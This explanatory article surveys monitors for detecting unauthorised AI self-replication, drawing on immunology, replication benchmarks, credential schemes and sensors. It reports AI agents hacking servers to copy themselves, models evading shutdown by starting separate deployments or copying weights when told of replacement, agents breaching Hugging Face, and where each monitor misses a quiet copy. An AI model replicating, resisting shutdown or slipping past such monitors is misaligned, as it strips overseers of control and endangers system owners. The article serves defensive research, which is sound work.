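# Artificial immune systems for detecting unauthorised replication: how such monitors are designed and where they fail

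## Replicators, monitors and how immune systems work

In computer security, an artificial immune system is software that watches computers or networks for intruders, including programs that copy themselves without permission. Its design is based on how animals fight infection. Computer scientists began building these systems in the early 1990s to protect against computer viruses. Other researchers revived the idea in 2025 and 2026 because AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision) had begun to copy themselves too.

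An agent can replicate by copying very little. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework for running agents, a few text files totalling about 50 kilobytes hold the instructions and memory that distinguish one agent from another. The model that does the agent's reasoning usually runs elsewhere, at a company that answers requests over the internet. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay of March 2026, gives a harmless example in which an owner tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. Overnight the agent rents a server through her account, installs the public framework there, copies its files across and starts the new instance. If she then forgets the copy, it keeps running unsupervised for as long as free hosting or somebody's money lasts. The same happens if she dies, which is the case that *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) takes up.

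From outside, the agent looks like "just another cloud-hosted web app that makes LLM [large language model] calls", as the essay puts it. It uses few resources and need not harm anyone. The hosting company can see a server that often contacts a model provider, the provider can see the requests, and a payment service may see the bills, but thousands of lawful applications look the same to all of them. A reader who commented on the essay added that a defender usually cannot open the agent's files and must judge by behaviour. Copying involves new servers, new accounts and outgoing files, but so does ordinary software deployment. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes agents that run in trusted execution environments, which are sealed regions of a processor that hide a program and its keys even from the machine's owner.

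Defenders sometimes catch malicious agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 researchers at the security firm Symantec captured the full instructions of an agent designed to carry out attacks without human approval. They used a honeypot, a decoy computer with no legitimate use, which imitated an unprotected AI service. The agent found the decoy because it was searching the internet for AI services to use at other people's expense. An unauthorised copy that stays quiet and pays for its own computing has no such reason to contact a honeypot.

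### The basic terms

A replicator is anything that causes working copies of itself to exist: a program, an AI agent, a machine or an organism. A backup of an agent's files on a disk doesn't count as a working copy until something runs it. Replication is unauthorised when nobody entitled to permit it has done so, though much copying is lawful. A monitor is an automated system that collects observations, decides whether they indicate a replicator and raises an alarm if they do. Its sensors are the points where it collects those observations, such as a computer, a network link or a payment service.

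Engineers judge a monitor by its detection rate, the share of real replicators that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 rented servers run unauthorised copies. If the monitor raises an alarm on 8 of those 10 and on 99 of the other 990, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. The two missed copies are false negatives, and the 99 alarms on lawful servers are false positives. A more sensitive setting usually raises both rates, so a designer has to choose between missing more copies and raising more false alarms.

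In *Computer Immunology*, the best-known statement of the immune comparison, Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (1997) chose to tolerate misses, reasoning that a monitor should have several layers and that one layer may catch what another misses. This is a fair argument as long as the layers do not all miss the same things. The argument is weaker for replicators than for other intruders, because a missed replicator keeps multiplying until another layer catches it.

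### What designers borrowed from biology

Vertebrates defend themselves in layers. Skin and mucous membranes keep most microbes out, and the body's acidity and temperature hinder many of the rest. A microbe that gets through triggers the innate immune response, which is fast and general. Scavenger cells engulf the microbes, and inflammation brings more of those cells to the site. Innate receptors bind molecules that whole classes of microbes share and the body's own cells lack, so this response needs no previous exposure to the particular microbe. Its counterpart in a monitor is a fixed rule that applies to every program.

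The adaptive response is slower and far more specific. It depends on white blood cells called lymphocytes, chiefly T cells and B cells. Each lymphocyte carries receptors of one shape, which bind only a small family of similar molecular fragments. Whatever a receptor binds is called an antigen. The fit need not be exact, but the cell reacts only when the strength of binding passes a threshold.

Biologists long puzzled over how the body makes enough different receptors. Forrest and her co-authors cite an estimate that a vertebrate must be able to detect as many as 10<sup>16</sup> patterns, with only about 10<sup>5</sup> genes from which to build the immune system and everything else. Geneticists have since lowered the human gene count to roughly 20,000. No animal could carry a gene for every receptor. Instead, each developing lymphocyte shuffles segments of its receptor genes, largely at random,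 so the population as a whole has receptors for molecules that none of the animal's ancestors ever met. This appealed to programmers, probably because antivirus software of the time mostly searched for patterns taken from known viruses, and random receptors suggested a way that software could detect new ones.

Because the receptors are generated at random, some of them bind the body's own proteins. Young T cells therefore mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where they meet fragments of those proteins. Cells that bind the fragments die. The rest enter circulation, so anything they bind later is probably foreign. Immunologists call this process negative selection, and Forrest's group turned it into an algorithm.

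Cells with the right receptor are rare at first, perhaps too rare to matter. In the late 1950s, the immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet explained how the body overcomes this with his theory of clonal selection. As Duhamel and Salzet (2025) summarise it in *Self or nonself*, a lymphocyte that meets its antigen begins to divide, and all its descendants carry the same receptor. The few suitable cells become many within days. Some persist after the infection, so the same microbe provokes a quicker and stronger response the second time. Edward Jenner used this immune memory in 1796 when he introduced vaccination against smallpox. A monitor gains something comparable when, after first encountering a replicator, it stores a signature, a pattern that identifies that replicator.

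Burnet's theory also required the body to delete or silence every clone that reacts to its own tissues. The body does this imperfectly, and in type 1 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis and lupus the immune system attacks the patient. At the start of the twentieth century, Paul Ehrlich, one of the founders of immunology, had held that an organism must somehow avoid such self-destruction, an idea he called *horror autotoxicus*. A monitor has the equivalent of an autoimmune response when it shuts down or damages the lawful systems it is meant to protect.

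Designers took two more lessons from how the immune system is organised. First, no central organ directs the response, so losing one part, such as the spleen, does not disable the whole system. Second, each animal has its own set of receptors, so a microbe that evades one animal's defences may not evade another's. Forrest and colleagues contrast this with computing, where many sites run identical protection, so a method that defeats it at one site works at all of them.

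### Self and non-self, or danger?

The description so far assumes that immunity means distinguishing self (what belongs to the body) from non-self (what does not). Forrest and her co-authors applied this assumption to computers, and saw at once that the distinction would be difficult to make there, because new users and new programs are legitimate changes to self and a network has no clear boundary like the skin. They also noted that microbes, like the body, consist largely of proteins, so the immune system has to discriminate between things made of the same materials.

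Immunologists also had difficulty with the distinction. *How tissue injury alarms the immune system* gives some everyday examples. A pregnant woman does not reject her fetus, although half of its antigens come from the father. Breasts begin to make new milk proteins in adulthood, long after the body has supposedly learned what counts as self, but the immune system does not attack these proteins. Brushing one's teeth often lets bacteria into the blood without causing sepsis.

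Charles Janeway revised the theory in the late 1980s, arguing that the immune system responds to molecular patterns that microbes share and the host lacks, so the real distinction is between infectious non-self and everything else. In 1994 Polly Matzinger went further and proposed the danger model, in which the trigger comes from the body's own cells. Cells that die normally do so tidily and cause no reaction, but cells that burst from injury or infection spill molecules that act as an alarm. Without that alarm, T cells that meet an antigen become tolerant of it, whether or not it is foreign.

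The three accounts make different predictions, which Pradeu and Cooper (2012), in *The danger theory*, set side by side, following Matzinger:

| What the immune system meets | Self/non-self | Janeway's infectious non-self | Matzinger's danger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self, harmless | No response | No response | No response |
| Self, dangerous | No response | No response | Response |
| Foreign, harmless, no microbial patterns | Response | No response | No response |
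| Foreign, harmless, with microbial patterns | Response | Response | No response |
| Foreign, dangerous, no microbial patterns | Response | No response | Response |
| Foreign, dangerous, with microbial patterns | Response | Response | Response |

The danger model explains well why the immune system tolerates the fetus and gut bacteria, which are foreign but do no damage. Its weak point is the term "danger", which Pradeu and Cooper say Matzinger and her colleagues use interchangeably with damage, stress and injury. The immune system attacks a transplanted organ even though the organ helps the patient, and Matzinger has to answer that the danger came from the surgery. Allergies are a bigger problem. If pollen provokes a response because the body wrongly treats it as dangerous, then "dangerous" means little more than "whatever provokes a response", and the explanation is circular. Pradeu and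 Cooper prefer the term "damage theory", since experimenters can look for damage, but even the evidence for damage as the trigger was patchy when they wrote. Heat-shock proteins, which stressed cells make in quantity, had been a favourite candidate for the alarm signal until other researchers suspected that bacterial contamination of the samples explained the effect.

Neither side has won outright. Duhamel and Salzet report that immunologists still accept deletion in the thymus as one of the core processes, and that a rough division into self and non-self remains useful for transplants. But they describe self as shifting with context and over a lifetime. An engineering survey, *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks*, notes that separating danger from non-danger is the same kind of problem as separating self from non-self.

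This choice affects which mistakes a monitor makes. A monitor that treats everything unfamiliar as an intruder will raise alarms over new lawful software, while one that waits for signs of damage will miss the copy on the rented server, which damages nothing. That copy isn't obviously foreign either, because it consists of a public framework and requests to a commercial model, exactly like the lawful agents around it.

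### A short history of the idea

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied self-reproducing automata, asking what a machine would need to build another like itself. The idea of programs that infect computers dates from the 1970s. *Fighting Computer Viruses*, a 1997 article by Kephart, Sorkin and two other IBM researchers, places the first well-documented outbreak in October 1987, when the Brain virus turned up on several dozen diskettes at the University of Delaware. A year later, Robert Tappan Morris released the "Internet Worm", which spread between networked computers around the world in less than a day.

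The contrast between those two cases was the practical argument for automation. A virus that travelled by diskette took months or years to establish itself, so human experts could keep up. Kephart and colleagues expected networks to let viruses spread without human help, and orders of magnitude faster. Their group at IBM built a prototype that sent suspect programs from personal computers to a central machine for automatic analysis. At the University of New Mexico, Stephanie Forrest and her collaborators worked on the random detectors already described. Neither project had much influence at first. Forrest and her co-authors admitted in 1997 that most people regarded the early attempts, including their own, as novelties.

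A parallel debate had meanwhile arisen in nanotechnology. K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) raised the possibility of microscopic machines that copy themselves without limit, later popularly called "grey goo", and proposed defensive machines that would work somewhat like white blood cells. In 2000 Robert Freitas calculated how quickly such replicators could consume living matter and what traces, chiefly waste heat, would reveal them, though nobody had built one. The newsletter Import AI (2025) later applied the term "grey goo" to software, writing of a step towards "cyber 'grey goo'" after an experiment with malware that used a language model already installed on the infected computer and so needed no outside infrastructure. Most computers have neither such a model nor a chip powerful enough to run one, so the technique was for the time being limited to high-end machines.

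By then experimenters had working replicators to study. Spore.fun, launched in December 2024, let AI agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and pay for their computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a market value of $500,000 could produce offspring with small random changes, and the design called for failed agents to delete themselves. Hu and Rong counted two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 only the original was still running. These agents reproduced openly and by design, so nobody had to search for them, but they showed copying and self-funding together outside a laboratory. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) has since defined the general type as a persistent AI system that gets and spends the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human participation.

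In May 2026 the security laboratory Palisade Research reported tests in which agents hacked into another computer and started a working copy there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, the success rate of the leading models had risen from 6% to 81% within a year. The target machines had weak defences and the researchers told the agents which ones to attack, so the figures measure skill at the task but are weak evidence of how far a copy would get outside the test. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model, so the researchers had the agent install a different, freely available model on the target as a stand-in.

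Proposals for defending against malicious AI have borrowed terms from immunology. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) called on the United States to build a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and react to departures from it. In *Agent-Native Immune System*, Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026) match each layer of their defence to a biological one. Isolating the agent from untrusted inputs corresponds to the skin, fixed rules and signatures to the innate response, newly generated "vaccines" to the adaptive response, and sharing vaccines between agents to memory. They also propose measuring an "Autoimmunity Rate", which is how often the defence intervenes when nothing is wrong. But their system runs inside an agent to protect it from hijacking. It would not make an unauthorised copy easier to find, and a copy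 that carried the same defences would be harder to disrupt.

The closest plan to a general monitor is *AI Immune System (AIS)*, a Japanese proposal from the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter. AI systems would watch one another across society and neutralise a deviant agent within 15 to 30 seconds. Humans would make the decisions in 2026 and 2027, and the system would become almost fully autonomous between 2032 and 2035. In the first planned trial, contestants will search conversation logs for agents that collude over insurance assessments, which is a different task from finding a copy that nobody knows about.

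## Deciding which copying is unauthorised

Most copying on computers is lawful, and much of it looks just like the copying a monitor should catch. Backup software copies whole disks every night. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, starts extra copies of a busy service and replaces copies that crash, without a person approving each one. Developers send each new release of a program to hundreds of servers. Programmers also "fork" projects, copying all the code to develop it separately, and by March 2026 they had forked OpenClaw about 51,000 times.

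All of this creates new files and processes, and often new servers and network traffic, just as a rogue copy does. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the full paper on Palisade's tests, list large file transfers and new model servers among the signs of an AI system copying itself, but acknowledge that both are routine wherever people work with AI models. A rogue copy differs in that nobody entitled to permit it did so. Sensors that record behaviour do not record permission or provenance (where the copy came from, and on whose instruction).

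Designers have to decide what counts as permission before they choose sensors or algorithms. Otherwise they cannot measure a false-alarm rate, because they don't know which test cases were authorised.

A program's behaviour sometimes shows that its copying is unauthorised. One that breaks into computers to copy itself almost certainly lacks their owners' consent. But companies also hire testers to break into their own systems, so the same program can do the same things with or without permission. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reported that attackers had used open-source AI tools made for such testing against real victims.

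### Four kinds of replicator

What permission means depends on what is copying itself.

| Replicator | What it copies | What a copy needs to run | What permission would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-spreading program (a virus or worm) | Its own code | A computer that will execute the code | Consent from the owner of every computer it enters |
| AI system that copies its model weights | The weights, and the software that runs them as an agent | Powerful graphics chips and a lot of disk space | A licence to copy the weights, and consent from the owner of the hardware |
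| Agent that copies only its agent files | A few small text files | A cheap server, a public framework and access to a model | An instruction from the agent's owner, within the terms of the hosting company and the model provider |
| Physical replicator (a machine or organism) | Its structure and the instructions for building it | Raw materials, energy and a suitable environment | A regulator's permit to build or release it |

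Self-spreading programs are the easiest case, since the people who write them rarely ask permission. AI may make these programs more adaptable. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a laboratory prototype that learns as it spreads. Its makers think it could help the world prepare for such malware. Experts disagree about how alarming AI worms are (Page, 2026, *You can't patch your way out of it*).

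Whether a copy of a model is authorised depends on both the weights and the server it runs on. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, subject to its licence, so a copy of one on a hijacked server is unauthorised only because of the server. If the weights are a company's secret, the copy is unauthorised wherever it runs. A commenter on *But have the weights left the server* argues that copying its own weights out of a company would be much harder for a model than breaking out of its sandbox (the closed environment in which developers train or test it), partly because of limits on outgoing data.

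An agent that copies only its files avoids that difficulty, but its copy stops working if the model provider or the hosting company refuses to serve it. A copy with its own weights needs no outside model, but it needs much more expensive hardware.

Nobody has yet built a general self-replicating machine of the kind Drexler and Freitas discussed. Organisms replicate without anyone's permission, so calling their replication "unauthorised" is useful only where people have engineered, kept or transported them.

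These categories leave open what counts as a copy of *itself*. An agent that moves its files to a new server and connects them to a different company's model keeps its instructions and memory but changes the model that does the reasoning. In Palisade's tests, Claude and GPT installed weights other than their own, so the new agent contained little of the original. A definition that requires identical copies excludes both cases, but one that covers any AI system setting up another also includes a lot of ordinary software work. The broader definition is probably safer for a monitor, provided it is combined with a careful rule about permission.

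### Where permission runs out

In the overnight copying case described earlier, Alice had told her agent, BobClaw, to copy itself to DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. That copying was authorised because Alice owns the agent and pays for the account, and DigitalOcean rents servers for purposes like this.

Suppose instead that Alice had said only, "Make sure you're always available." Running a second copy on another server is an obvious way to obey. She did not ask for a copy, but she asked for a result that copying achieves, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as permission.

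An owner might also ask for one copy, which then makes another. Her request authorises the first copy, but it authorises the second only if each copy inherits permission to replicate. If permission is inherited, a single request authorises any number of copies. A designer should therefore assume that it is not, and require the owner to grant separate permission for further copies.

Alice might also give an instruction she has no authority to give. If BobClaw belongs to her employer, or the server belongs to a stranger, her consent is not enough to authorise the copying.

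The copying is clearly unauthorised if Alice tells BobClaw never to copy itself and it does so anyway, through the same account. But DigitalOcean sees the same customer rent the same server and upload the same files as in the original story, and the model provider and the card company see no difference either. The only evidence that the copying is unauthorised is Alice's instruction, which is probably on her own computer.

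The forgotten copy is harder to classify. Alice permitted the copying, so it was authorised at the time. Her permission for the copy to keep running has arguably lapsed, and if she has died, there may be nobody left who can renew it. If the copy makes further copies, those are unauthorised under the rule just suggested. A monitor that checked only the first act of copying would have had no reason to raise an alarm.

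### What AI systems can already do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that measure the separate skills a model would need to replicate itself. The tests cover obtaining model weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. In one task, the model has to buy computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives scores for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

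Models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. A real replicator would have to complete every stage in turn without anyone noticing. A model with an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time. The institute warned that its tasks are simplified, and judged that the models of the time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

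Palisade's study joined the stages together. Researchers gave an agent a single prompt and a target computer running a website with one deliberate weakness. They counted a success only if a copied model ended up answering requests on the target. The headline rise from 6% to 81% compares Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and leaves out every run in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures changes some of the results considerably:

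| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

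The 81% comes from only 36 runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 65% to 90%. The interval for Opus 4 is about 2% to 18%, so the improvement is real, though its exact size is uncertain. Refusals are still weak protection. Air and colleagues found them inconsistent, and people can remove safety training from open-weight models altogether.

The Qwen models copied their own weights, so theirs is the truer case of replication. In one run, the small Qwen model in the table spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, starting a working copy on each. Palisade also built a simulator that applies the measured success rates and copying times to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder reports that Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours in this simulator, a figure the researchers present as an upper limit.

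The supply of targets is the weakest part of that extrapolation. Every target needed graphics chips with enough memory to run the model, and few computers on the open internet have them. The test machines also had none of the firewalls and intrusion detectors that a real company would use, and they exposed login details in ways that real websites rarely do. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory. But they did not train any model for the task, and the newest one they tested dates from March 2026, so current models may well do better.

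Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested whether agents would copy themselves without being explicitly told to. They ran each agent as a service on a Kubernetes cluster and told it to keep the service continuously available, while an automatic process kept shutting down instances to save resources. The process would also remove any new instances started in the same place, so to succeed an agent had to create a separate deployment (an independently managed group of instances) that the process did not touch.

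Of 21 model variants, all from mid-2025 or earlier, 18 launched at least one new instance in some runs, but only seven created the separate deployment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 70%. Some variants made far more copies than they needed. Gemini 2.5 Flash exceeded the limit of three instances in 80% of runs and completed the task in only 20%.

Liu and colleagues treat the separate deployment as an escape, but the case for calling it unauthorised is thin because the operators had asked for uninterrupted service and told the agent to take "appropriate measures". Alice does much the same when she asks BobClaw to stay available. The agents also used commands that human operators use every day, so a monitor on that cluster would have recorded what looked like routine administration. More troublingly, the group had found in earlier experiments that a threat of shutdown could lead some models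 to replicate even where their instructions prohibited it.

### Whether any have escaped

No self-sustaining AI replicator appears to have turned up in the wild as of early December 2026. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into other systems and out of containment, but that full escape was still hypothetical. The Spore.fun agents had their makers' permission to reproduce, and their offspring did not last.

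Several incidents came close to unauthorised replication in some respects. OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of the AI company Hugging Face that lasted several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents that also appeared to be OpenAI's made backup copies of their messages on a German programming wiki when a moderator began deleting their pages, but Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions* doesn't describe the agents copying themselves. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reported that an agent from a laboratory associated with Alibaba used computing power meant for its training to mine cryptocurrency, but gave no sign that it copied itself. The attack agents in Google's November 2026 findings were tools that people had set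 up and were running, as far as Help Net Security describes them.

This absence is only modestly reassuring, because each of these agents attracted attention by doing something conspicuous, and a quiet copy would not. Evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate is also mixed. UK AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests, but Air and colleagues cite other experiments in which models tried to copy their weights elsewhere, usually after researchers had told them they would be replaced or retrained.

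### Recording permission

If a monitor cannot tell from behaviour whether copying is permitted, it needs a written record of permissions to check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on this with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST used the paper to ask how organisations should identify and control agents that act with little supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

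A public registry is the most ambitious proposal. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that agents do business through legal entities called A-corps, and that a national registry list each entity's owner and public keys. An agent would sign a request with its private key, and anyone could use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine. A bank could therefore confirm within milliseconds that a request came from a registered entity, and trace its owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further and proposes tying each entry to a person's verified legal identity and refusing to register any agent whose ownership is unclear.

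Alice owns BobClaw in nearly every version of her case, so the registry entry has to state what she allowed as well as who the owner is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what such a record should contain, including the environments in which the agent may run and whether it may create further agents. It also gives each agent one of four states: registered, active, suspended or retired. A retired agent stays on record, so an investigator who finds a copy still running can tell who owned it and when permission ended.

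Expiring credentials deal with copies that the owner has forgotten. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the owner issues the agent a signed credential that names them both, lists what the agent may do and specifies how long its authority lasts. The owner can also revoke it early. If Alice's credential lasted 30 days, a copy she had forgotten would become visibly unauthorised within a month. This works only if Alice has to approve each renewal. If BobClaw can renew the credential itself, a valid credential no longer shows that anybody still wants BobClaw running.

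Not all of these schemes address copied keys. A signature proves that the signer held the private key, but not which instance signed. If an agent copies the key along with its other files, an unauthorised copy will be trusted as its parent was. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys one remedy, in which an intermediary holds the credentials and passes on only approved requests, so the agent's files alone give a copy no access. Each new copy would then have to apply for access, and a monitor can count these applications.

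The survey also covers a method for revoking the authority of agents that several people share. The method treats each grant of authority as a link in a network and cancels links one at a time. The agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of grants still reaches it. That seems right for a team's agent when one member leaves, but it also means that one careless grant can keep a copy authorised after everyone else has withdrawn theirs.

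*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted body exists to issue credentials under them. The nearest precedent is Let's Encrypt, a free service that issues the certificates behind secure websites, but no single organisation has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents. There is also no reliable way to tell everyone who might check a credential that its issuer has withdrawn it. Short expiry dates avoid this problem but require constant renewal, which suits long-running agents badly. Payment companies may be the first to establish a working system, because they can refuse a transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol in which the user signs a mandate tied to the details of a particular purchase, and a Visa protocol that identifies agents to merchants.

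All these schemes leave out the agents that nobody registers. The guarantee in *Law at the Speed of AI* against one owner posing as many holds only "within the registered population", and most unregistered agents will probably belong to hobbyists, small firms and people in countries without a registry. Suppose a hosting company runs 100,000 agents, of which 90,000 have valid entries and 20 of the rest are unauthorised copies. If the company shuts down every unregistered agent, it removes those 20 along with 9,980 that were doing no harm. It would do better to treat a missing entry as a reason to ask who the owner is. If Alice had never registered BobClaw, she could answer that question in a minute, as long as she was still alive and could be reached.

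## Choosing where to watch and who runs the monitor

When BobClaw copies itself to a rented server, the hosting company, the model provider and the card company each record part of what happens. They don't routinely share these records with each other, so the monitor's designer has to decide which records to collect and who may combine them.

| Sensor | Who controls it | What it records | What it misses |
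|---|---|---|---|
| Individual computer | Its owner, or the owner's employer | Files, running programs and the connections they open | Every other computer |
| Cloud host | The hosting company | New accounts and servers, resource use, traffic in and out | The purpose of most programs, and servers at other hosts |
| Model provider | The company that serves the model | Requests to the model and its answers | Copies that use another company's model or their own weights |
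| Payment service | Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | Who paid whom, when and how much | What the server does, and any computing that is free or stolen |
| Network operator | Internet providers and companies' own network staff | Addresses, times and amounts of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Network telescope | Whoever holds a block of unused addresses, often a university | Attempts to contact addresses where nothing runs | Programs that contact only addresses they already know |
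| Honeypot | Anyone who sets one up | Everything a visitor does on the decoy | Everything that never visits |

### What each sensor can see

A sensor on the computer itself collects the most detail. Software in the kernel, the core of the operating system, can log every file a program opens and every other program it starts. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They note that an agent cannot easily falsify kernel logs, even if it alters its own logs. But only somebody who controls the machine can read them. A company can put these sensors on all its own computers, but the server that BobClaw rented won't have one, because BobClaw set it up.

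Even an observer with detailed data cannot always tell an agent from its owner, because an agent working on the owner's laptop uses the same browser, hardware and connection. One software engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that looking for technical differences between the two would be "futile", and advised defenders to treat agents like human users and watch for harmful acts.

The hosting company is better placed to notice a copy on a rented server, since it creates the server and carries its traffic. It could usually also read an ordinary server's disk, but contracts and privacy law limit when it may do so. It cannot look inside the sealed processors that some agents use, so in practice it judges mostly by outward behaviour.

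Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, datasets and small applications, detected the OpenAI agents mentioned earlier after they broke into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model was already sorting the company's security logs to separate real signals from daily noise, and a combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. Other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, where people would have needed days. But the agents had moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, and the company afterwards changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The agents also stole passwords and took tens of thousands of actions, which gave the sensors much more to detect than a copy running unobtrusively on a paying customer's account would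 have.

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had complete records of the incident. Hugging Face could not tell from its records which model was behind the attack, but OpenAI could, because its security staff had separately noticed unusual activity by models it was evaluating. By the time the two companies made contact, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion.

A model provider can often see more than the host. A model keeps nothing between requests, so a framework such as OpenClaw has to send the agent's instructions, and whatever memory it needs, with each request. The commenter who argued that defenders see only surface behaviour was largely right about hosts, but the provider receives much of the text that defines the agent. If two servers send nearly the same text, that is some evidence that one is a copy of the other, but it doesn't show whether Alice approved the copy. Some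 business customers can also switch off the logging of requests and answers.

Providers have caught misuse this way. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which attackers used its Claude Code agent against about thirty organisations. The agent did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic judged that the attackers were sponsored by the Chinese state. In a later attack on Mexican government bodies and water utilities, the intruders used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither provider's records would have covered the whole attack.

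A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called monitoring traffic to the model providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today." A leading model needs at least eight to sixteen specialised chips to run, and few companies operate such equipment at scale, so any agent that relies on a leading model must contact one of them. This is a good argument for agents that copy only their files, but a replicator does not need a leading model. The small Qwen model that copied itself in the tests by Air and colleagues runs on a single chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and a copy running its own weights on such a chip never contacts a model provider.

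An agent that pays for its computing leaves a trail of payments. Renting that chip all day costs $24 to $48, and Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent using a commercial model could run up about $75 a day. Banks and card companies can see charges of this size, but thousands of small software firms pay similar ones. Many cryptocurrency ledgers are public, so anyone can follow the money, but they seldom show who or what holds an account. An agent that uses free hosting or hijacked computers makes no payments for them. Bollinger and colleagues list the financial traces of agents among the subjects that most need research.

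Network operators see a lot of traffic but little detail. Encryption hides what a server sends, but the operator can still see that the server looked up a model provider's address and connected to it every few minutes all night. Many lawful developers' servers do the same, so only unusual timing or volume stands out. Outsiders cannot see these connections unless somebody on the route shares the records, though they can consult a few public sources, such as the logs of new certificates for secure websites. Bollinger and colleagues rate the feasibility of spotting replication across servers as low from public sources and high for a monitor with legal access to the companies' own records.

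A network telescope is a large block of internet addresses that nobody uses. Since no computer there offers a service, any traffic that arrives is a mistake, a search for targets, or a reply to a message with a forged sender address. Telescopes were good at detecting the worms of the early 2000s, because many of them tried addresses more or less at random. Since nothing at these addresses replies, a telescope usually records only the first attempt to connect, so it can show that something is spreading but not what it is.

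### A honeypot for AI agents

A honeypot replies to its visitors, so its operators can learn more about them. Palisade Research built one to find out how often AI agents attack computers on the open internet. The decoy, described in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024), imitates a poorly protected machine that accepts remote logins. The researchers placed it at ten addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that sounded sensitive, and made sure it appeared in search engines popular with hackers.

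The harder part was telling AI agents apart from the ordinary automated programs that constantly attack such machines. The researchers hid short instructions in the decoy's welcome message, files and answers to commands. A simple program ignores these instructions because it follows a script, but a language model may follow them. A human might too, so the researchers also measured response time. In their tests, agents built on the model GPT-4o typically responded within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read the text and type an answer. The researchers called a visitor a potential agent if it followed the hidden instructions, and a confirmed agent if it also responded fast enough.

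In about three months, the decoy received 8,130,731 contacts, eight of them from potential agents. One of the eight often waited more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov suspected it was a human who had followed the instructions. By December 2025, the last month on the public dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the totals had risen to 16,629,593 contacts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed agents.

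That is roughly one potential agent in every 1.2 million contacts, but the number of agents is uncertain. The dashboard's list of origins shows that the 14 are contacts from only seven addresses, and ten of the contacts came from just three addresses. There may have been fewer than 14 agents. There may equally have been many more, because an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have passed for an ordinary program. The figures are also a year old, and agents have become much better at hacking since.

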